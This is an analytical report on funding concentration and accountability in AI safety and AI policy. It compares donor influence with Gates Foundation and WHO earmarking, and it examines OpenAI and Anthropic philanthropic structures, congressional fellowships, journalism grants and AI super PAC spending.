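Kochi's worry about independent reviewers applies directly to AI safety. On the best available estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. Suppose that each researcher had one funder, and that the number of researchers each funder supported matched its share of the money. The chance that two researchers picked at random both depended on Coefficient would be:

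0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52

A journal or grant panel would then have to deliberately look for a reviewer with a different funder. Some people in both fields are also afraid to speak openly. The people who declined to be interviewed in Germany resemble those who, according to Dan Hendrycks, were afraid to sign the statement against Anthropic.

However, global health has stronger checks on a mistaken donor than AI policy does. Trials eventually showed that IPTi worked less well than its supporters had hoped, and WHO had the authority to withhold approval. AI policy has no such trials, and its government institutes are much newer than WHO. Governments also remain the largest funders of global health, while an AI safety group that loses its main private donor may have few public alternatives.

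AI safety grantees could also have less time to prepare for a loss of funding. The Gates Foundation plans to close in 2045, which gives its grantees almost two decades, but a fall in AI share prices could reduce several AI safety funders' budgets within months.

The comparison with global health is weakest for donors who hold AI equity. The Gates Foundation's history shows how a dominant donor can affect which topics researchers choose and how willing they are to disagree, even when the donor has little to gain financially. It is a much weaker guide to cases where grantees study the company that made the donor rich. Drug companies' sponsorship of trials of their own products is a closer precedent for those cases.

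## What happens to an institution when most of its money is earmarked?

WHO could withhold its approval from a malaria treatment that a major donor supported, but it has little say over how it spends most of its income, because donors earmark about three-quarters of it for purposes they choose. Partly for this reason, some WHO programmes have more money than they planned to spend, while others have less than half of what they need.

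### Where WHO's money comes from

WHO's member countries pay dues, called assessed contributions, based on their wealth and population. WHO can spend these dues on any part of the budget its members have approved. Most of its other income comes from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations, companies and other UN bodies.

WHO sorts voluntary contributions by how freely it can spend them. Core contributions have no conditions. WHO has some choice in how it spends thematic contributions but must meet the donor's reporting requirements. Specified contributions are for particular programmes, and WHO must spend them within a set time.

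In 2025, WHO had revenue of $3.1 billion. According to Think Global Health, 83% of this was voluntary, while dues supplied only 13% of revenue. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* reports that specified contributions now make up 91% of voluntary money, compared with 87% in 2022–23. The earmarked share of all revenue is therefore:

0.83 × 0.91 = 0.76

This is not a recent development. Devex puts earmarked contributions at 78% of WHO's revenue from 2014 to 2023, or almost $25 billion.

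WHO has estimated that its member countries directly supply nearly 60% of its programme budget, counting both dues and voluntary gifts, so private foundations are not mainly responsible for the earmarking. Governments often fund different priorities from the ones they approved when they voted on the budget. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that WHO officials asked governments to stop using earmarked money to divert the organisation from its approved priorities.

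### Surpluses and shortages in the same budget

As of March 2025, WHO had raised, or expected to raise, 96% of its two-year base budget, which covers most of its work apart from polio and emergency appeals. But WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) shows large differences in funding between programmes.

| Programme | Budget | Funding, including expected gifts | Share funded |
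|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, vaccines and diagnostics | $319 million | $360 million | 113% |
| Essential health services | $1,535 million | $1,706 million | 111% |
| Preventing epidemics | $324 million | $245 million | 76% |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies | $486 million | $283 million | 58% |
| Preparing countries for emergencies | $405 million | $202 million | 50% |
| Protecting people from ruinous health costs | $113 million | $49 million | 44% |

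WHO's essential health services programme had $171 million more than its budget. That surplus could have covered the $64 million shortfall in protection from health costs and about half of the shortfall in emergency preparedness, but WHO cannot move money specified for one programme to another. WHO also had $383 million that it had not yet assigned to any programme, which would narrow some of the gaps.

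Earmarking is only part of the explanation, because WHO also decides where its flexible money goes. Essential health services received 38% of the flexible money for technical programmes, almost the same as their 39% share of those programmes' planned budgets. Emergency preparedness received 10%, which matched its share of the planned budgets. WHO therefore divided its flexible money roughly in proportion to programme size, when it could have given more to the programmes that donors had neglected. It defends the large allocation to essential health services by citing the programme's size and high priority.

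A programme's funding level was a poor guide to how many of its targets it met. According to WHO's *Executive Overview* of its work in 2024–25, emergency preparedness met six of its seven targets despite its funding gap, while essential health services met seven of 15. There are too few targets to support a firm conclusion, however, and some may be much easier than others.

Earmarking can leave an institution short of money for salaries. WHO relies heavily on flexible money to pay staff. In March 2025, its headquarters had about 120% of its base budget but still forecast a salary shortfall of $159 million, half the total for the whole organisation. WHO had plenty of money for particular projects but could not use it to pay people who worked on something else.

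WHO closed the salary gap by the end of the year, partly by cutting travel and not replacing retiring staff. By March 2026, 2,507 people had left, including 1,232 whose posts WHO had abolished. The loss of US money was a major cause of these cuts. Earmarking made them harder to spread across programmes, because WHO could not use a surplus in one programme to save jobs in another.

Earmarked grants can also make jobs less secure and create more paperwork. If a grant lasts 18 months, a manager cannot safely promise anyone a job for longer. In a hypothetical programme with 12 such grants, where each donor wants two reports a year that take three days each to write, the reports would take 72 working days, or about a third of one manager's year. WHO's financing report does not estimate either effect.

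### The plan to raise dues

In 2022, WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in steps to cover half of the base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% increase for 2024–25 and another 20% for 2026–27, in a second vote that WHO (2025) called historic. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that China and one other country had opposed the second increase at a board meeting earlier that year.

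By then, the United States had announced that it was leaving. WHO stopped expecting the unpaid US dues and cut its forecast of dues for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million. This loss exceeded the roughly $191 million that the first 20% increase had added. WHO also lost $259 million in US voluntary contributions that it had not yet spent.

The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) reports that the US had ended all funding. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the debt at $278 million and notes that WHO does not consider the withdrawal complete until the US pays. The State Department has said the US will not pay.

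Dues paid for 17% of the base budget in 2024–25. The second increase should raise that share, but the US withdrawal has made it much harder to reach the target of funding half the base budget from dues. The estimates below assume that the US would have owed the same proportion of dues as before, that nobody takes over its share, and that the base budget stays at $4.2 billion.

| | With US dues | Without US dues |
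|---|---|---|
| Dues for 2026–27 | $1.38 billion | $1.06 billion |
| Share of the base budget | 33% | 25% |
| Increase needed in both 2028–29 and 2030–31 to reach half | 23% | 40% |

Even the rise to 25% is partly due to a smaller budget. WHO had planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2026–27, and the same dues would have covered only 20% of that. The estimates also assume that every remaining member pays in full, but WHO collects about 70% of what it is owed. Members that fall too far behind can lose their vote, and nine had lost it by May 2026.

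WHO's members will decide on the next increase in May 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026) reports that Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead WHO, wants countries to contribute more. He also thinks WHO should spend larger sums on fewer projects instead of trying to replace the money it has lost.

### Why donors earmark

Donors have good reasons to earmark. A government that pays for a vaccination campaign can tell taxpayers how many children the campaign reached, but it cannot easily tell them what its share of WHO's general budget achieved. Some people Gerdkamp and colleagues interviewed in Germany thought that foundations' focus on measurable outcomes had made global health more professional and accountable. Others thought this focus put work on health systems at a disadvantage, because its benefits are harder to measure.

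Earmarking also protects donors from an institution that manages money badly or ignores its own priorities. The Center for Global Development argues that WHO has ignored its priorities. WHO promised to protect its core work, which the think tank believes is mostly global leadership and disease security run from headquarters. Yet WHO cut its headquarters budget by 16% and made smaller cuts to regional and country offices. A donor who agrees with the think tank might reasonably prefer to fund only disease surveillance.

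But donors and recipients may disagree about what the core work is. Botswana, speaking for 47 African countries, asked WHO to preserve its support for regional and country offices. The Center for Global Development itself says it is unclear whether WHO or its members were responsible for the pattern of cuts. If the members wanted that pattern, a donor who used earmarks to reverse it would be overruling them.

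An earmark can also have little effect if the institution already planned to spend its own money on the same work. Suppose an AI policy institute has set aside $1 million of core funding for research on testing AI models, and a donor gives it another $1 million that it may spend only on that research. The institute can pay for the research with the grant and spend its own $1 million on something else. The donor gets an accurate report on the promised research, but the grant has in effect paid for a different project. An institute with no core funding cannot do this, so earmarks restrict it much more.

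An earmark might even protect an AI policy institution's independence. A director worried about offending technology companies may quietly drop a critical study if the institution can spend the money on something else. If a donor has paid specifically for that study, the director has to return the money or explain why the study was dropped.

### Grants to AI policy organisations

Nobody appears to have published a count of how much AI policy money is for projects and how much is general support. Researchers could produce at least a partial count from foundations' published grant records. For example, *Partnership on AI (PAI) 2020 Renewal Grant*, from Pierre and Pam Omidyar's funder Luminate, lists 24 months of general funding for a nonprofit that develops guidance on responsible AI. This one grant doesn't show what is normal in the field.

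Even a complete count could mislead, because a grant's label does not always show how freely the recipient can use the money. A large university centre can spend general support on almost any AI question, but an evaluator that only tests models for dangerous abilities will probably spend it on those tests, much as it would a project grant. Researchers would therefore need to record what other work each recipient does.

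Partnership on AI says it does not let companies earmark their primary funding, a rule that aims to prevent them from having undue influence over its agenda or particular programmes. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the organisation in 2016, and it now has more than 120 partners, most of them civil society groups. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, primary corporate funding is always general operating support, which companies give as charitable donations.

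The rule removes an important kind of pressure, because a company cannot use its main donation to fund research it likes while leaving an unwelcome subject without money. It also simplifies disclosure. In its *Funding Disclosure* for one study, Partnership on AI names Apple as a corporate donor, explains the rule and states that it paid for the whole study itself. Some of that money may have come from Apple, but Apple did not choose the study.

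The word "primary" allows exceptions. In March 2025, Partnership on AI announced that it was launching a fund with Microsoft to support a new group of AI experts. If Microsoft's contribution can go only to that group, it is earmarked in the ordinary sense, although it may not break the rule. The rule also does not cover philanthropic funders, which supply a growing share of the organisation's income. In May 2026, Partnership on AI received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund, for work on AI transparency and accountability (Partnership on AI, 2026).

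Companies can also influence the organisation without earmarking anything, because they help to write its guidance. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) examines two of its projects on AI-generated images, video and audio. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the 18 institutions that took part in at least one of them, alongside news organisations and human rights groups. Leibowicz, who worked on both projects, acknowledges criticism of the organisation's closeness to industry but argues that civil society groups often want to work with companies. Company involvement can make the guidance more practical, and a rule about donations was unlikely to settle how much say companies should have in it.

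### Core funding also has to be renewed

Core funding lets an institution choose its subjects, but the donor still chooses whether to continue the grant. Luminate, for example, renewed its general support for Partnership on AI for two years. An institute that publishes a report that offends its main donor therefore risks losing the same share of its budget whether the grant is core or earmarked.

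The United States' withdrawal of core funding from WHO shows how much damage a single large contributor can do. US dues were not earmarked, and membership obliged the country to pay them, but WHO had no effective way to collect them.

Losing core funding can also hurt more than losing the same amount of project money. An institute that loses a $1 million project grant can close the project. If it loses $1 million of core funding, it may have to cut the managers, accountants and senior researchers on whom all its other projects depend. A director may therefore be even more reluctant to offend a donor who provides most of the institute's core funding than one who funds a single project.

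## To whom do large donors answer?

The people a foundation tries to help usually have less power over it than voters have over a government or customers have over a company. They do not choose its directors, and they cannot take their business elsewhere because they are not paying. *Epidemiological accountability* (Reubi, 2018) quotes Bill Gates's 2009 annual letter, in which he wrote that a foundation lacks "customers who beat you up when you get things wrong" and has no share price to show how it is doing.

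The people AI safety donors want to protect are even more scattered. They include everyone an AI disaster would harm, even people not yet born, and most have never heard of the donors.

### Complaints about the Gates Foundation

Critics in global health object to the Gates Foundation's secrecy and its freedom from outside control. David McCoy and Linsey McGoey wrote that foundations lack transparency and accountability. Stuckler and Siegel complained that very few people choose a foundation's priorities and partners, and that they do so in private. In a 2009 editorial, The Lancet singled out the foundation's first guiding principle, that "the interests and passions of the Gates family" drive its work, and asked whether such a "whimsical" principle was good enough.

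Openness would solve only part of this problem. A foundation that published its reasons for every grant would be easier to criticise, but its critics still could not overrule it. The Lancet also called for the foundation to bring experienced global health leaders into its management. That might improve decisions, but a foundation that appoints outsiders can usually also remove them.

Private donors are not unique in having beneficiaries who cannot remove them. A patient in Malawi who relies on British aid cannot vote out the minister in charge of it, and an AI law passed in Washington or Sacramento affects people all over the world who have no vote there. Unlike a private donor, though, a minister has to answer to at least some voters.

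### Rob Reich's case for foundations

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich examines whether foundations belong in a democracy. He regards a large foundation as an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny as well as thanks. The foundation lets a rich person pursue a private idea of the public good with a tax subsidy, potentially forever. Because other taxpayers bear part of the cost, Reich does not accept that the donor's choices are purely private.

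He nevertheless defends foundations as risk-takers. Elected officials avoid projects that might fail before the next election, and companies avoid those that will never make a profit. A foundation faces neither pressure, so it can fund long experiments that may come to nothing. If an experiment works, an elected government can decide whether to adopt it, which leaves the final decision with the public. On this view, foundations' freedom from outside control is useful, provided they do take risks.

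Reich's defence fits the early history of AI safety, when Coefficient Giving funded research that governments and most other donors ignored. It fits AI policy less well, because the public's final decision is less independent if the donor who funded an idea also funds the think tanks and government fellows who advise on adopting it. Reich also assumes that a foundation is free from market pressure, which is not true of a foundation whose wealth consists of shares in one AI company.

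### Counting lives saved

Reubi rejects the claim that large donors answer to nobody. He studied the Bloomberg Initiative, a campaign against smoking in developing countries that Michael Bloomberg launched in 2007. The Gates Foundation joined a year later with $125 million. Reubi found that the donors combine financial audits with statistics on disease and death, a system he calls epidemiological accountability.

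The audits cover what grantees do. Grantees log each workshop and each visit to a politician, and submit monthly and quarterly reports. Auditors inspect their offices and receipts. One grantee had to take an evaluator to about thirteen partners, including journalists and members of parliament, to confirm that the reported work had happened. Grantees receive the next instalment only if they have reached agreed milestones.

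The statistics cover changes in smoking. WHO counts the countries that have adopted recommended policies, such as tobacco taxes and advertising bans, while the CDC runs household surveys of tobacco use. A computer model combines this information with assumptions about how well each policy works, then estimates the number of lives saved by comparing the result with a scenario in which nothing changed.

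A Bloomberg official told grantees that progress on policy had doubled this estimate from 7 million to 14 million. Such figures tend to be too high. Reubi cites research on the Global Fund that found grantees have a reason to exaggerate when their funding depends on results. Estimates of a policy's effect may also come from small, unusually well-run studies, and several donors may each claim credit for saving the same life.

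Critics can still use the count of 14 million, because anyone can compare it with the Bloomberg Initiative's goal of preventing 100 million deaths by 2020.

Reubi thinks the audience for these figures is global health experts. Microsoft's investors could sell their shares if Gates ran the company badly, and New Yorkers could vote Bloomberg out as mayor. Experts can publish criticism, which Reubi argues has already forced philanthropists to change how they work.

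But this is a much weaker sanction. Investors and voters can penalize someone who disagrees with them, while an expert has to persuade or embarrass the donor. The Gates Foundation, for example, declined The Lancet's invitation to respond to the 2009 study of its grants. Many experts also need the donor's money, and McCoy has described scientists censoring themselves for fear of losing it.

### What could an AI safety donor count?

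AI safety donors cannot count deaths from a catastrophe that has not happened, but they could estimate how many lives a grant might save. Suppose a donor believes that a grant reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people by one in 10,000. The expected number of lives saved would be:

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

If the true reduction were one in a million, the answer would be 8,000. No later observation could show which figure was right, so the calculation mostly reflects the donor's opinion.

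The closest parallel to the tobacco policy count would be the share of frontier models that developers release only after an outside test. This would be easy to check, but it would measure safety only if the tests worked. The Bloomberg Initiative chose policies that research had already shown to reduce smoking, and AI policy has little research of that kind. A donor with AI equity might also prefer to count voluntary commitments because they cost AI companies less than binding rules.

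Counting AI accidents has a different problem, because better reporting would make the total rise even if the systems were becoming safer.

Tests with known answers look more promising. Researchers could hide 20 dangerous flaws in a set of models and ask an evaluator to find them. If the evaluator found 12 this year and 16 next year, its detection rate would have risen from 60% to 80%. A donor could publish that result, and outsiders could repeat the test. But the test would cover only the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant, and it would not measure whether a grant to a think tank had improved a law.

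### Two donors attached to AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund have very different legal forms, but both might answer to people whom an ordinary foundation can ignore, because corporate law gives shareholders and directors powers over a company.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the grants? | The foundation's directors | Anthropic's board now, four managers later |
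| Who can remove them? | Their fellow directors, or a court | The board's electors now; rules for the managers still to come |
| What must it publish? | A yearly tax return listing its larger US grants | No list of grants |
| Who could object to a grant in court? | State attorneys general | Anthropic's stockholders |

Neither arrangement gives a rejected applicant or a member of the public any formal power.

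### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts its stake in the company at 26%, but its control comes from a separate right to appoint the company's board. *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the foundation appoints every director on that board, and that nearly all of its own directors also sit on it.

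Largely the same people run OpenAI and decide which charities its shares will support. If a group that campaigns for strict limits on OpenAI applied for a grant, almost everyone voting on the application would also have duties to OpenAI. This is an institutional conflict of interest, and the directors could not easily solve it by recusing themselves because too few would be left to vote.

When OpenAI announced the structure in October 2025, it argued that the company's success would give the nonprofit more to spend on its mission. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that anyone would have designed the structure from scratch. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had to adapt its existing structure when it later needed investors' money.

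The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets, could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring but allowed it on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

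These conditions deal mainly with the company's products and offer little protection to a critic who applies to the foundation for money. An attorney general could act if directors spent charitable funds on themselves, but would struggle to challenge the foundation's lawful decision to fund a friendly think tank instead of a hostile one. The tax return would not help much either, because it lists the grants the foundation made but not the applications it refused.

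OpenAI's history also shows that a legal power to remove someone may not work in practice. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* how the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

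Fried says that Altman selected the current directors, and he does not think the new structure constrains them any more than the old one did. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon. But if the agreement got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change it.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced its public benefit fund on 18 October, a month before the company went public. Anthropic promised the fund 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and said the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final prospectus, confirms that Anthropic has since transferred the 5%, about 847 million non-voting shares.

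The threshold for the first addition is a share price 50% above the $83 offer price, and each later threshold is 50% above the last:

$83 × 1.5 = $124.50
$124.50 × 1.5 = $186.75

The share price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days and average above it over the last ten days. Even then, the board may decide to add nothing. Anthropic compares the plan to executive pay. Technology companies often give their leaders more shares as the company grows, and Anthropic says it will devote those shares to the public instead. The plan also increases the fund's interest in Anthropic's success, because a fall in the share price could delay the next addition.

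The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. It gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches. Anthropic plans to keep its own AI safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. In the announcement, Anthropic does not say whether the fund will support outside safety groups.

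Anthropic also promised that "none of the Anthropic equity held by the LLC" would pay for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad. On a natural reading, this also covers cash from selling the shares, but it is less clear whether it covers other money that Anthropic might put into the fund. The fund could still influence policy, since publishing research is not normally lobbying. For example, it could pay a think tank to write a paper against a proposed testing law, and Anthropic could then cite the paper when lobbying with its own money. The promise as worded would not prevent this, though nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to do it.

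For now, Anthropic's board decides how to distribute the money. Once the board approves a governance structure for the fund, four managers will take over: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its mission. Anthropic explains that normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, which encourages directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. To counter this, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trustees are meant to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company.

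The founders control the other three seats. They also jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Anthropic justified this in a filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Ya Libnan, 2026, a repost of a Reuters report).

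The fund's managers therefore have close ties to everyone who might supervise them. Three are founders, and the fourth, Shah, chairs the trust that elects most of the board. Zinner notes that the trustees also choose their own successors and can serve an unlimited number of one-year terms. Shah has another possible conflict because he heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity that could reasonably apply for a grant. He could step aside from decisions about its applications, but the founders could hardly step aside from every application by a group that wants to regulate or criticise Anthropic.

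Published accounts disagree about who, if anyone, can overrule the trust. Fried said in June that a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found no such power in the company's pre-IPO charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is secret. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the later filing that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

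Fried considers such a power healthy, because guardians whom nobody can remove may go too far and damage their own cause. His example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The following year, Unilever overrode them by giving that company permanent rights.

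That is a good argument for making guardians answer to someone, but investors are a poor choice when the money may go to a company's critics. They benefit from a higher share price, as do founders and employees with shares. Giving investors more power over the trust would make the fund more accountable but could worsen its conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) quotes DeVaan, a critic who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, as saying that the public should define AI companies' "altruistic mandate". She spoke four months before Anthropic announced the fund, but nothing in its published design meets her objection.

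Anthropic has said it will give more details about the fund's governance in the coming months, and plans to report publicly on progress towards its public benefit goals. It has not yet said who can replace the four managers, when they must step aside, or whether it will publish a list of grants. The answers will matter most to AI policy groups, which may have to decide whether to apply before they know who else the fund supports.

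## What has technology money done in AI policymaking and the press?

Technology donors have paid for congressional staff who work on AI, reporters who cover it and election campaigns over how to regulate it. Some critics say AI safety donors help the leading AI companies capture their regulators, and others say these donors distract lawmakers from harms AI already causes. Safety advocates say the industry's own money blocks regulation.

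### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set aside nearly $3 million to pay technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created that year, runs the programme. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) reported that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

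The arrangement is legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit it. Open Philanthropy had several ties to AI companies besides its main donor's stake in Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Luke Muehlhauser, who handled its AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide these ties.

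Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme has no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He added that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

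The denial about screening is hard to reconcile with a 2022 document that Politico found. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would look at applicants who shared its concern about global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Senate offices told Politico that their fellows worked under senior staff and that senators made their own decisions. That is probably true, but a fellow who drafts a bill can still affect which options the senator considers. Congress also has few technical experts, and Zwetsloot argued that offices need them to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. Without a Horizon fellow, many offices may have had no such expert.

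Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described Horizon's approach as "the same playbook" that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had used. In 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office, and that the office's lawyer had raised ethical concerns about its links to him.

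Donor-paid posts have continued. In late 2024, Muehlhauser still counted Horizon's fellows among the grantees of Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor. In July 2026, fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised one-year posts for AI and cybersecurity specialists in federal offices. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, and it remains unclear in 2026. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the host offices checks which bills a fellow works on.

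### Grants to Washington think tanks

Open Philanthropy gave think tanks far more than it gave Horizon. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which was nearly all its funding. In 2023, the RAND Corporation received $5.5 million for research on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. He had been CSET's founding director, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

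In the month of the AI grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed members of the Omidyar Network a plan for licensing AI developers. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

Alstott was a well-known effective altruist who may already have favoured licensing, so the timing does not show that the grant produced the plan. The secrecy is a problem regardless of who paid, because critics of licensing could not respond to a proposal they had never seen.

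### The Tarbell Center's reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Fellows train for three months, then spend nine months at a host such as *TIME* or *MIT Technology Review*, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

The centre has also promised $10 million in grants to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant is $480,000 for an NPR video podcast (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announced a rival fellowship that focuses on AI's current effects and pays nine journalists up to $25,000 each, or at most $225,000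 in total.

Almost all of Tarbell's money comes from two sources. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in gifts from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient gave 89% of that amount and Jaan Tallinn 8%.

In September 2026, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Tallinn and Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, so the word "allies" has some basis. But it poorly describes what they want from the company, which Moskovitz has publicly asked to slow down.

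The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (November 2025) found that AI safety and regulation were among the topics Tarbell fellows covered most often, but it did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters. Many of the stories it listed were on subjects that reporters without a Tarbell salary also cover, such as deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm and the energy use of data centres. A fairer test would compare how a newsroom's AI coverage changed after a fellow arrived with how coverage changed at similar newsrooms that had no fellow.

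Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors have editorial control, and that it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and knowledge of AI, "not ideological alignment". A hostile newsletter article, Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, describes and mocks the centre's other rules, under which independent judges score applications, Tarbell's staff do not see stories before publication, and every funded piece carries a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, the centre's director, told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell".

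The disclosure rule has worked in at least one awkward case. NBC's fellow reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told readers that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

These rules protect individual stories, but not the choice of which subjects get a reporter. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom that cuts other reporters while keeping an AI reporter it doesn't have to pay has changed its priorities, even if no donor sees an article before publication.

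Tarbell also has a view on the disputed question of whether transformative AI will arrive within 20 years. In an appeal to donors on Manifund, a website where charities raise money, it listed journalists' scepticism about this among the problems it hoped to address.

Some people Tarbell's reporters interview are also donors. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 gift after several Tarbell journalists had contacted him for articles. He praised their accuracy and critical questions. The gift is far smaller than Coefficient's funding, but readers of a story quoting him would probably want to know about it.

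### Super PACs on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew another $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected.

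Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, also reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition may have little effect if the nonprofit has other donors, because it can spend their money on campaigns and Anthropic's on its other work.

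Gage gives these totals for the 2026 midterm elections, as of 6 November.

| Side | Spent | Main sources of money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and allies | $27.9 million | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First and other groups that want stronger rules | $44.4 million | Anthropic's leaders and staff, other technology workers, unions | Public First's Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost |

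*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million. On either count, AI groups supplied only about 2% of outside spending on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) put at $3.69 billion based on election filings.

Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, the publication that Hashim and Irwin write for. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, and Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* describes the publication as a Tarbell project. Anyone can check the tracker's totals against the public filings. Readers have more reason to be cautious about Transformer's commentary, in which it accused Leading the Future of trying to buy AI policy with "obscene amounts of money".

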